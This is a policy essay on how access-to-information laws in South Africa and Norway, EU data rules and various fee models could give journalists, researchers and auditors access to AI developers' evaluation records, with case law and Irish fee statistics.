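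The cigarette ruling could eventually matter more for AI evaluations. Suppose the EU set a legal limit on how well a model may perform on a particular hacking test, and the test was available only to paying customers. A consumer group that wanted to check whether a model complied could argue that it needs free access to the test, just as the foundation needed the method for measuring cigarette smoke. The EU could reasonably publish the method and the scoring rules but withhold the questions that would help an attacker or that later models might train on. The consumer group could then run a similar test with its own questions, but it could not reproduce the official score exactly.

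## Countries where access laws bind private companies

Most access laws cover an AI developer's records only once a public body has a copy. South Africa and Norway also let people demand records directly from a company, so their laws are the closest existing model for a right to demand records from an AI developer. South Africa's law covers all kinds of records, but only if the requester needs them to exercise or protect a right. Norway's law covers only environmental information, and the requester doesn't have to give a reason.

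### How a request works in South Africa

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to information held by another person if they need it "for the exercise or protection of any rights". The *Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000* (PAIA) puts this right into practice and binds sole traders, partnerships, political parties and companies. It covers records a company holds, even if someone else wrote them, and records its independent contractors hold in that role. If a developer hires an auditor, the auditor's working papers might therefore count as the developer's own records.

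Each company must publish a manual that describes the kinds of records it holds. The requester fills in an official form, which asks for a postal address or fax number in South Africa. She must name the right she wants to exercise or protect and explain why she needs the record.

The company has 30 days to decide and can take another 30 for a large search. If it doesn't reply, that legally counts as a refusal. A company that refuses must give reasons, and must still release any part of the record that it has no ground to withhold and can reasonably separate from the rest.

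After a refusal, the requester has 180 days to complain to the Information Regulator, the state body that oversees the Act. The Regulator can examine the records and order the company to release them. A company head who ignores the order can go to prison for up to three years. Either side can take the dispute to court, where the company has to prove that its refusal was lawful.

### South Africa's fixed fees

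In South Africa, the state sets the fees, and the *Regulations relating to the Promotion of Access to Information, 2021* make it an offence to charge any other fee deliberately or through gross negligence. Each request to a private company costs 140 rand (R140). The first hour of searching for and preparing the record is free, and each further hour costs R145, up to R435 in total. Printed pages cost R2 each.

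The requester reaches the maximum charge after four hours of work, so she would pay no more for the 20 hours in the hypothetical request. If the company emailed the 600 pages, she would pay R575 (a few tens of US dollars), compared with R2,895 without the cap. A paper copy would add R1,200.

A journalist, a university researcher and a commercial auditor would all pay the same. People on low incomes get no discount, because their exemption applies only to requests to public bodies, according to the Information Regulator's *PAIA Fee Structure and Exemptions* (2026). A company must return any deposit if it refuses the request, but the Act does not provide for a refund of the R140 fee.

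### When a South African company can refuse

A company must refuse a request if releasing the record would endanger someone's life, unreasonably disclose personal information, breach a confidentiality agreement with a third party or reveal another company's trade secrets. It may refuse in order to protect its own trade secrets, its software, the security of its computer systems, or research that disclosure would seriously disadvantage. It may also withhold other commercial or technical information if releasing it would be likely to harm its business.

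Because of the rule on confidentiality agreements, a requester should usually ask the developer rather than its outside evaluator. An evaluator that has promised to keep the developer's secrets would have to refuse, but the developer could not refuse on the basis of a promise made for its own benefit.

Two exceptions limit a company's grounds for refusal. First, a company can't use its own commercial secrecy to withhold test results for a publicly available product or service if they would reveal a serious public safety or environmental risk. This doesn't cover preliminary tests that the company ran to develop its testing methods. Second, despite almost any ground for refusal, a company must release a record if it would reveal a substantial breach of the law or an imminent and serious risk, and the public interest clearly outweighs the harm of release.

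### The ArcelorMittal case

The leading judgment on requests to companies is *Company Secretary of Arcelormittal South Africa v Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance* (2014), from South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal. In December 2011 the Alliance, a nonprofit group, asked ArcelorMittal South Africa, which made about 90% of the country's steel, for its Environmental Master Plan. Specialists had drawn up the plan between 2000 and 2002 for the company's predecessor, Iscor. It recorded pollution at the Vanderbijlpark steelworks and set out a 20-year clean-up, initially estimated to cost about R1.3 billion. The Alliance later asked for records on a second site, where the company had dumped hazardous waste.

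The group said it wanted to check that ArcelorMittal was obeying environmental law. The company's lawyers first asked how the group knew of the plan's "alleged existence", although the company had cited the plan in its annual reports. In April 2012 the company refused both requests, saying the group had not identified a right.

In court, ArcelorMittal added that the plan was out of date and scientifically flawed, so it could not help anyone monitor the company's current behaviour. It also accused the group of going on a "fishing expedition" and acting as a parallel regulator.

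In November 2014 five judges unanimously ruled for the group, holding that a requester needs to show only that she reasonably requires the record in the circumstances. The group met that test by relying on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and three environmental statutes. The company's pollution affected the public, and the group had already failed to get the documents from the authorities.

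The court also rejected the argument that the plan was out of date, because old measurements provide a baseline for judging later ones and outsiders could examine the alleged flaws. It dismissed the objection that the group was acting as a parallel regulator, since environmental law encourages public participation and the company's own 2010 annual report had promised to engage with the group. The judges accepted that private companies have a weaker duty to disclose than the state, because a requester has to justify a request to a company. They also repeated an earlier warning against forcing companies to open their books over minor errors.

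An AI developer might similarly argue that tests of a model it has since replaced are obsolete. A researcher could reply that she needs the old scores to judge whether the new model is safer. But she would have to connect the scores to a right. The group in the ArcelorMittal case could point to pollution that had already happened, and she might have no comparable harm to show.

### Researchers and companies as requesters

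A decision by the Information Regulator (2026) helps university researchers. The Centre for Applied Legal Studies at the University of the Witwatersrand asked the mining company Sibanye-Stillwater for annual reports on whether it had kept its promises to local communities, relying partly on the constitutional freedom of scientific research. The Regulator accepted that a university's request for research purposes is likely to be in the public interest, and ordered the company to release the reports.

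Sibanye had argued that people might misinterpret the reports and damage its reputation and share price. The Regulator dismissed this as "mere speculation", according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling For Private Bodies Under PAIA*. The commentary objects that the Act requires only likely harm, which is always a prediction. That is a fair point, but a company can support a prediction with evidence, for example by naming a contract it expects to lose.

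Companies can also make requests. *Nowhere to Hide*, by Swart, Lutuli and Jeppie, reports that in January 2026 the Regulator ordered the Johannesburg Stock Exchange to give trading records to a company investigating suspected market manipulation.

Of the three people in the hypothetical request, the university researcher therefore has the clearest path. The journalist could rely on freedom of expression, but the Act's condition would exclude almost nobody if wanting to write a story were enough. Wanting to sell a report is not a right, so the auditor would probably need a client with a right to protect.

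The process is slow. The Vaal group waited almost three years for its final judgment, and the university centre waited two years and nine months for the Regulator's order.

### Whether South Africa's law covers foreign developers

The definition of a private body in South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA) includes any company and does not mention where it is based. The court for the area where the requester lives can also hear a case. In the ArcelorMittal judgment, the court said companies operating in South Africa, "whether local or international", have "no room for secrecy" about the environment in circumstances like those of the case.

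Campaigners used South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA) to ask large technology companies for records that included assessments of risks to the country's elections, according to Moonstone's *Information Regulator turns to SAPS over PAIA non-compliance*. Meta refused, arguing that the law didn't apply because its head office and data were abroad, although it had an office and staff in South Africa. The Information Regulator rejected that argument in August 2024 after a preliminary investigation, according to the Press Council's *Investigation launched into Meta's attempt to avoid South African law* (2024). Google, X and TikTok also refused the campaigners' requests.

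In November 2025 the Regulator was still seeking a legal opinion on its power over companies registered abroad, according to Mawson (2025), *SA's information watchdog takes on 'Big Tech'*. A South African official could struggle to enforce an order against a developer with no staff or assets in the country. The Regulator considers its powers under the Act too weak even against local companies, and in September 2026 it was seeking stronger ones, according to Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches*.

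### Norway's Environmental Information Act

Norway's *Environmental Information Act* took effect in January 2004. It goes further than the Aarhus Convention by giving the public a right to information from private companies, according to Norway's report to the convention's members (UNECE, 2008). The details here come from the Ministry of Climate and Environment's English translation of the act (2003), which leaves out later amendments.

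Anyone can ask a company established in Norway about aspects of its business that may have an "appreciable effect on the environment", including its raw materials and products. The company must hold this information, so it can't avoid answering by failing to keep records. Environmental law elsewhere usually covers only documents that already exist. The Norwegian government's *New Act on the Right to Environmental Information* gives the examples of a factory telling its neighbours what it releases and a paint dealer answering questions about harmful substances in his products.

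The right extends to environmental damage from making or distributing a product abroad, as far as information is available. If a Norwegian shop sells garden furniture made of rainforest timber, it may have to ask its supplier about the damage.

A company can refuse if the request is clearly unreasonable, if disclosure would make it easier to harm vulnerable parts of the environment, or if it is important for competitive reasons to keep technical or business matters secret. It can also dismiss a request that is too general. But none of these exceptions applies to information about pollution that harms health or may cause serious environmental damage, or about measures to prevent it.

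The company may charge for information the requester is entitled to only if regulations allow it. It normally has one month to answer, or two if the request would take a disproportionate amount of work. The requester then has three weeks to appeal to the Appeals Board for Environmental Information. The case is decided by majority vote of a chair with a law degree, a member from the private sector, and a member from an environmental, consumer or media organisation. The board's decisions can be enforced without a separate lawsuit.

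### Applying the two laws to an AI developer

In Norway, a resident who asked a developer how much electricity it used to train a model in a data centre near her home would have a good chance of getting the figure if the developer had a business established in the country. Energy is an input to the developer's work, and the developer must hold information about inputs that may appreciably affect the environment. The developer could argue that a training run on hydropower emits very little, or that rivals could estimate its computing power from the figure. The Appeals Board would have to judge whether keeping the figure secret really matters for competition.

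In South Africa, the resident could rely on her right to a healthy environment and the ArcelorMittal judgment. Her case would be weaker if the developer had trained the model in Texas, because she would have to explain how a distant power station affects her rights.

Norway's law does not cover a developer established only abroad. A resident who wants to know a foreign model's energy use could instead ask a Norwegian company that sells a chatbot built on it. If a chatbot counts as a product, that company might have to ask the developer for the figure, but the law does not oblige the developer to answer. EU law wouldn't help the company much either, because the AI Act's list of information for downstream firms does not include energy use.

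Norway's law would not help the university researcher get tests of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because it covers health only as far as the environment, or factors that affect it, may affect people. The researcher would have a better chance of getting an audit of a model that controls a chemical plant, because the audit could describe likely pollution or measures to prevent it.

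South Africa's law covers both files, and the researcher could rely on her freedom of scientific research. Her chances would be best if the tests revealed a serious danger from a chatbot on sale, because the developer could not claim its own commercial secrecy for those results. It might be able to keep reassuring results secret. The researcher can't tell in advance which kind she is asking for, so it helps that the Regulator and the courts can read the file.

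The developer could still claim that disclosure would damage its research or expose weaknesses in its computer systems. To overcome those claims, the researcher would need the second exception, which requires an imminent danger or a substantial breach of the law. Results for a model that the developer uses only internally would be even harder to get, because it is not available to the public.

| Request | South Africa | Norway |
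|---|---|---|
| Energy figures from a developer based and training there | Good chance if the requester shows a link to her rights | Good chance unless competition justifies secrecy |
| Energy figures from a developer based and training abroad | Disputed, with a weaker link to her rights | No right against the developer, but a local seller may have to ask for them |
| Safety test results from a local developer | Possible, especially if they show a serious danger from a model on sale | No, unless they concern the environment |

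### Objections to binding private companies

The most practical objection to binding companies is cost, since taxpayers don't fund a company's replies. South Africa's fee cap would cover only a small part of 20 hours' work. Its Act lets public bodies refuse requests that would unreasonably divert their resources, but doesn't let companies refuse on that ground. Companies' main protection is that requesters must show they need the record to exercise or protect a right, which should discourage idle requests. Norway lets companies refuse clearly unreasonable requests and answer jointly with others.

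A large AI developer could reuse a redacted file for later requests, but the expense would be a greater burden on a small company with few staff. An access law for AI could adopt the revenue threshold that California and New York already use for their heavier duties.

Both laws protect trade secrets, but neither lets a company withhold a whole document because one page is sensitive. South Africa's exception for dangerous test results is the best feature for an AI law to copy, since it removes commercial protection where the public most needs the information. However, it could discourage companies from looking for alarming results that they would have to release, so a right of access would work better alongside a duty to test.

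Rivals could use the same laws to study a competitor. In South Africa, a rival must identify a right that the record would help it exercise or protect, so curiosity about another company's methods would not be enough. The company may also refuse if it can reasonably expect disclosure to harm it in competition. In Norway, a rival needs no reason, but it can get only environmental information, and the competition exception applies.

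Neither law can stop a rival from sending a request through someone else or from reading what a journalist publishes. A company must therefore assume that anything it releases to one person will reach everyone. Neither law is designed to give qualified researchers confidential access to sensitive test data.

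## How different fee rules would work for AI evaluation material

A legislator who gave outsiders a right to AI evaluation material would have to decide who pays for supplying it, and so would a developer that opened its files voluntarily. The main options are to publish the material for free, charge the marginal cost of supply, charge for staff time, sell commercial licences, vary the price by requester, or provide free access funded by a levy on developers.

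Suppose a developer holds the 600-page file in the hypothetical request, and its employees' time costs $100 an hour. Finding the pages takes 12 hours ($1,200), redacting them takes 8 hours ($800), and copying electronic pages costs nothing. The table shows what each person would pay if nobody else had asked for the file. The licence price is an assumption, since the developer could choose any figure.

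| Rule | Journalist | University researcher | Commercial auditor | Who pays the rest | Who is most likely to give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free publication | $0 | $0 | $0 | The developer | Nobody |
| Marginal cost of supply | $0 to $800 | $0 to $800 | $0 to $800 | The developer | Whoever would have to ask first |
| Staff time | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Nobody, for the supply | Journalists, and researchers without grants |
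| Commercial licence | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Nobody | Everyone without a paying client |
| Price by type of requester | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | The developer | Small auditors |
| Levy on developers | $0 | $0 | $0 | All large developers | Nobody, unless the fund runs out |

Free publication costs the developer $2,000 once, however many people read the file. It doesn't put off readers, but employees who expect a file to go online may write less in it. A law could limit this by listing what an evaluation report must contain.

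Charging for staff time is fair only if the developer bills for the work once. The developer finds and redacts the pages for the first request, so three people who ask together should split the charge, paying about $667 each. The rule also rewards poor record-keeping, because disorganized files take longer to search and the developer can bill for the extra time.

Governments have often charged less than the full cost. Emily O'Reilly (2004), then Ireland's Information Commissioner, compared fees in several countries in *Review of the Operation of the Freedom of Information (Amendment) Act 2003*. Western Australia charged for applications but not searches, so at the rates she lists, a request with a 12-hour search would have cost €18 there, compared with about €266 in Ireland and about €420 in New Zealand. A draft UK scheme would have charged 10% of the search cost, or $120 for the invented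 file.

Under a commercial licence, an auditor can pass the price on to a client, but a journalist or researcher usually can't. The developer can also set the price high enough to discourage everyone. Charging by type of requester, as US freedom of information law does, avoids this for journalists and researchers, but someone has to decide who counts as a journalist. If the developer decides, it can classify a hostile blogger as a commercial customer.

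### The marginal-cost rule in the Open Data Directive

The EU's Open Data Directive covers the re-use of documents held by public bodies, but it doesn't give anyone a right to see a document that the body may lawfully keep secret. According to COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data* (2025), re-use is free in principle, but public bodies may recover the marginal costs of reproducing, providing and disseminating a document. They may also charge for anonymising it and for protecting commercially confidential information.

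For the invented file, this rule would let the developer charge $800 for redaction but probably not $1,200 for searching, unless "providing" a document includes finding it. The ICO takes nearly the opposite approach to environmental information, accepting some charges for searching and discouraging charges for redaction.

A second copy costs almost nothing to produce, so the first requester pays for everyone. The auditor and the researcher could wait for the journalist, who has a deadline, to pay the $800. A law could prevent this by making the developer either publish the redacted file after the first request and bear the cost itself, or refund part of the first requester's fee when others ask.

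Some public bodies can charge more, including those that must earn a substantial part of their income. They may recover the cost of collecting and producing the material and make a reasonable return. A private developer could argue that it resembles these bodies more than it resembles a ministry, because taxpayers don't fund its work. A legislator who wanted cheap access to test data would therefore have to copy the main rule without this exception.

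The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would repeal the directive and move its rules into the Data Act, a law on sharing data. The marginal-cost principle would remain, but public bodies could charge very large enterprises more, especially "gatekeepers", the dominant platform companies designated under the Digital Markets Act. The higher price could include the cost of producing the data and a reasonable return. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, points out that these companies could have to pay even when supplying the data costs nothing.

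Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* quotes the proposal's reason for this, which is that a few companies have gained considerable economic power by accumulating data. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, raised a practical objection on a mailing list hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation (Eclipse Foundation's *Non-CRA*). Reda argued that if everyone else gets the data free under an open licence, a very large company can copy it from one of them.

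Reda's objection applies to any rule that sets prices by type of requester. An auditor charged $2,000 could instead read the copy the journalist posted online. The developer could collect the $2,000 only by forbidding the journalist to share the file, which would defeat the purpose of giving it to her. Prices of this kind work better for things that buyers can't pass on, such as queries to a model.

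On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the national governments' position on the proposal. That position keeps the higher fees for very large enterprises, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Talks on the final text can begin once the Parliament has adopted its own position. The higher fees would affect AI files only if a public body held them and allowed their re-use. A large rival might then pay more for the files than a newspaper, but a developer that holds the only copy would have no new duty to release it.

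### Reasonable compensation in the Data Act

The Data Act's pricing rule, Article 9, is designed for private companies. It governs what they may charge when the law requires them to share data with another business, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU Data Act in practice*. Freshfields' *Data Act essential 3* adds that the terms must be fair and reasonable, and that the rules can apply to sharing required by other EU laws.

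Under Article 9, the price can cover the cost of making the data available, a share of the investment in producing it, and a profit margin. Small and medium-sized companies and nonprofit research organisations pay no more than the cost of making the data available, if they have no links to larger companies.

Suppose the developer spent $100,000 on the tests in the invented file and expects 20 buyers. It could charge a large auditing firm $7,700, made up of $2,000 in supply costs, $5,000 towards the tests and a 10% margin. The university researcher would pay at most $2,000 if her university qualified as a nonprofit research organisation. The journalist's price would depend on who owned her newspaper. A small local paper would also pay at most $2,000, while a large media group could pay the full $7,700.

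These figures are lower than the $20,000 licence but still high for someone who only wants to check a safety claim. The rule suits data that a buyer will use to make money, since it seems fair for the buyer to share the investment. It is harder to justify for safety tests, which developers run mainly to make their own release decisions. It would also lead to disputes over which costs count, such as those of abandoned tests or computing that the developer would have bought anyway.

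The European Commission has tried to settle some of these arguments. In February 2026 it consulted on its draft *Guidelines on the calculation of reasonable compensation* (2026), a subject that Slaughter and May call one of the most contentious parts of the law. The Digital Omnibus does not appear to reopen the Data Act's core rules on access to data from connected products, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

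Article 9 doesn't set the price of the documentation that the AI Act already requires, because it applies only to sharing duties that took effect after 12 September 2025. A new EU right to AI test data could fall under Article 9 by default if both sides are businesses. Lawmakers who wanted free access would have to say so in the new law.

### What happened when Ireland introduced fees and removed them

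Ireland provides the best evidence on how fees affect requests. From 7 July 2003, it cost €15 to ask a public body for non-personal information, €75 to have a refusal reviewed internally, and €150 to appeal to the Information Commissioner. People who asked for their own records paid nothing.

O'Reilly collected figures from 37 public bodies. In early 2004 these bodies received less than half as many requests as a year earlier, and 75% fewer requests for non-personal information. Journalists made 83% fewer requests and businesses 53% fewer.

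These figures exaggerate the effect, because news of the planned changes had caused a surge of requests in early 2003. Comparing October to December 2003 with the same months of 2002 avoids the surge, and on that comparison non-personal requests were still down by two thirds. Journalists sent government departments 92 requests a month in 2002 and 28 a month in early 2004.

Requests for personal information, which remained free, stayed at about their 2002 level. This suggests that people had not simply lost interest in using the law. But the same reform made it harder to obtain cabinet papers and records of internal deliberations, which journalists often want, so the fee probably doesn't explain the whole fall in other requests.

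The effect on the press lasted. The Irish Times' *Fees blamed for fall in use of FoI Act by media* reports that journalists made more than 3,000 requests in 2001 and fewer than 1,000 in a later year.

Ireland abolished the €15 fee in October 2014, according to A&L Goodbody's *Information Commissioner publishes Annual Report for 2014*. Requests rose by 38% in 2015, which Peter Tyndall, then the Commissioner, attributed in the first instance to the end of the fee (The Irish Times' *Watchdog calls for law change on politicians’ ‘private papers’*). There were 30,417 requests in 2016, 50% more than in 2014, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Annual Report 2016* (2017). The share of non-personal requests rose from 22% to 39%, so their number grew from roughly 4,500 to 12,000.

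The 2014 law also covered more public bodies, which accounts for some of the rise. The police, one of the bodies added, received 459 requests in 2016, less than 5% of the increase since 2014.

Public bodies struggled to keep up with free requests. The number of unanswered requests grew by 12% during 2016, and in 105 cases that reached the Commissioner the public body had missed both deadlines, up from 60 the year before. Tyndall blamed public bodies for not assigning enough staff. Brendan Howlin, the minister who abolished the fee, acknowledged the strain but ruled out bringing the fee back, according to The Irish Times' *Freedom of Information requests soar after fee falls*.

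Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. O'Reilly reports that the Canadian province of Ontario introduced much lower fees in 1996 and that requests fell by more than 20%. The Australian state of Queensland already had an application fee when it added processing charges in November 2001. Its non-personal requests rose from 5,122 in the year before the change to 5,561 in the year of the change, and there were 5,545 the year after. This may be because an application fee deters people more than a later charge that many never have to pay.

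If €15 was enough to discourage newspapers, $2,000 would probably discourage most of them. None of these places charged for AI files, and a journalist might pay more for a scoop about a dangerous model than for a minister's expenses, but requesters have to pay before they know what a file contains.

### Reasons to charge

Someone has to pay for the work of supplying files. In a debate recorded by the Oireachtas (2004), Ireland's parliament, a speaker complained that newspapers would not pay €15 for a request but expected taxpayers to cover most of its €125 cost. An AI developer would itself have to cover any cost that the fee did not.

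Fees have recovered little money. O'Reilly's office had collected €15,125 in appeal fees by the end of March 2004, far less than it had spent on setting up the scheme. Public bodies in her sample had charged for searches in only about 6% of the cases where they could have. She cites the academic Alasdair Roberts, who found that Ontario's fees saved money mainly by reducing the number of requests. An AI developer might collect its fees more diligently, but most of its savings could still come from people giving up on requests.

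Redaction is the best candidate for a charge because it is skilled work that the developer would not otherwise do. But a developer can reduce that work by putting sensitive details in a separate annex when it writes a report, and it has less reason to do this if it can bill outsiders for redaction.

Mass requests are a newer worry because an AI agent can write hundreds of them in an afternoon. If someone sent 500 requests for different files and each took 20 hours, the developer would have to do $1 million worth of work. A flat fee of $15 per request would raise $7,500, although it might discourage the sender.

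A right to refuse abusive requests would deal with them more precisely than a fee. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a similar idea in the Council's text on personal data. Under that text, an organisation could treat requests as excessive if it could show abusive intent, for example when someone sends many nearly identical requests only to cause harm. An AI law could also let developers combine related requests, as UK departments can. The law would need an outside body to hear complaints, because developers may treat any persistent critic as abusive.

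Developers also fear that rivals will use cheap access to copy their models, but charging for access is a poor defence against a rich company. At the list prices used earlier, 2,500 short answers from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $76, so 5 million would cost about $152,000. A rival could easily afford that, while the university researcher could not. A cap on free queries would better separate researchers from rivals, because a typical evaluation needs thousands of answers and copying a model needs far more.

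### Reasons not to charge

Supporters of fees can accept the Irish evidence and propose waivers for the people whom fees put off, but waivers help only some of them. O'Reilly reports that Ontario reduced or waived its additional charges in 35% of cases in 2002. But people have to apply without knowing whether they will get a waiver, and some will not bother. Requests in Ireland collapsed even though it had discounts for people on low incomes and let public bodies reduce search fees for matters of national importance.

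A second objection is that payments compromise an evaluator's independence, but this danger comes mostly from the developer's freedom to decide who gets favourable terms, which a fixed price limits. A researcher who pays the same $2,000 as everyone else owes the developer nothing, whereas one who receives a discretionary discount may worry about losing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar pressure on evaluators who depend on cooperative relationships with developers for access to future models.

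That freedom also lets a developer choose friendly reviewers without refusing anyone. It could quote the full price to a critic and waive it for a researcher who has praised its work. Developers can reasonably say that they need to screen people who ask for sensitive material, and that they can't support every project. A published tariff would address the concern about favouritism, because everyone could see what others should pay. Screening is better left to an outside body, as it is for researchers who seek private platform data under the Digital Services Act.

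### A levy on developers

Under a levy, each large developer would pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would reimburse any company that had to supply a file. Access would be free for requesters, and a heavily scrutinised developer would not have to cover the cost of answering every request itself.

The sums would probably be small. If outsiders made 300 requests a year like the invented one, the work would cost $600,000. If the fund also paid for 100 large agent tests at the $16,600 each estimated earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, the total would be about $2.3 million. Even if a single developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in California and New York, paid all of it, the levy would be less than 0.5% of its revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise suggests that even a small levy could sometimes support a large expansion of auditing.

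The fund would need to control its costs. If it paid for every hour a developer claimed, companies would have no reason to keep their files in order. A fixed payment of $3 a page would give the developer $1,800 for the example file, so the developer would make a small gain if the work took under 18 hours and a loss if it took longer. Ireland's experience suggests that demand would also grow once requests were free.

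Who controls the fund matters more than its size. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions levies run by an industry body or an independent entity, and an industry body could favour evaluators that its members like. The paper also lists payments by insurers, regulators or large customers as alternatives. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, but they would commission reports for their own use, which wouldn't help the journalist. The paper doesn't recommend any of these models, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

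### Material that should stay closed at any price

A fee can't make dangerous material safe to release. Suppose 30 of the 600 pages contain test questions about making a pathogen, with expert answers for scoring the model. A $20,000 fee would keep out the journalist and the researcher but not a hostile government or a well-funded terrorist group. Every requester should get the number of questions, the scoring method and the results, but not the questions or answers.

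Other test data has to stay closed so that developers can't train their models on the questions, and *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that auditors must keep some of their methods private. This secrecy can often end when the evaluator retires the test. A hacking task based on a software flaw may also become safe to publish once users have installed a fix, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous.

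A developer could show some material to certain people under conditions without making it public. The Digital Omnibus includes such conditions for protected data held by public bodies. A public body may remove or combine confidential details, or let people work on the data remotely in a secure computing environment. If remote access would endanger other people's rights and interests, it can require them to come to a secure site. It may check their methods and results, and normally must make them promise confidentiality.

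These conditions can replace a fee because they serve some of its purposes better. An application and a signed promise discourage casual requests, and a secure environment limits copying by rich and poor users alike. A legislator would still have to fund the secure environment, perhaps from the levy. Otherwise users could bear the cost as a hidden fee. For example, a researcher who has to spend three days at a site in another country may pay more for trains and hotels than she would have paid for the file.

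The power to check results also needs limits. Under the proposal, a public body can ban the use of results containing information that jeopardises other people's rights and interests, but it must explain the ban clearly. If a developer had the same power over research on its own models, it could ban the use of an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret. A regulator could check the results instead, and the developer could point out genuine trade secrets.

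For especially sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests letting a few members of the audit team read it on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using an AI tool to summarise or analyse what the developer can't share directly. Auditors would need to test the tool on files they can read before relying on its output.

Confidential access suits the journalist less well than the researcher and the auditor, because she needs documents that her readers can check, while they can publish a conclusion without revealing the evidence. She would gain more from a rule that made the developer publish a redacted file for free, along with a statement from someone who had read the redacted parts on whether they would change a reader's conclusions.
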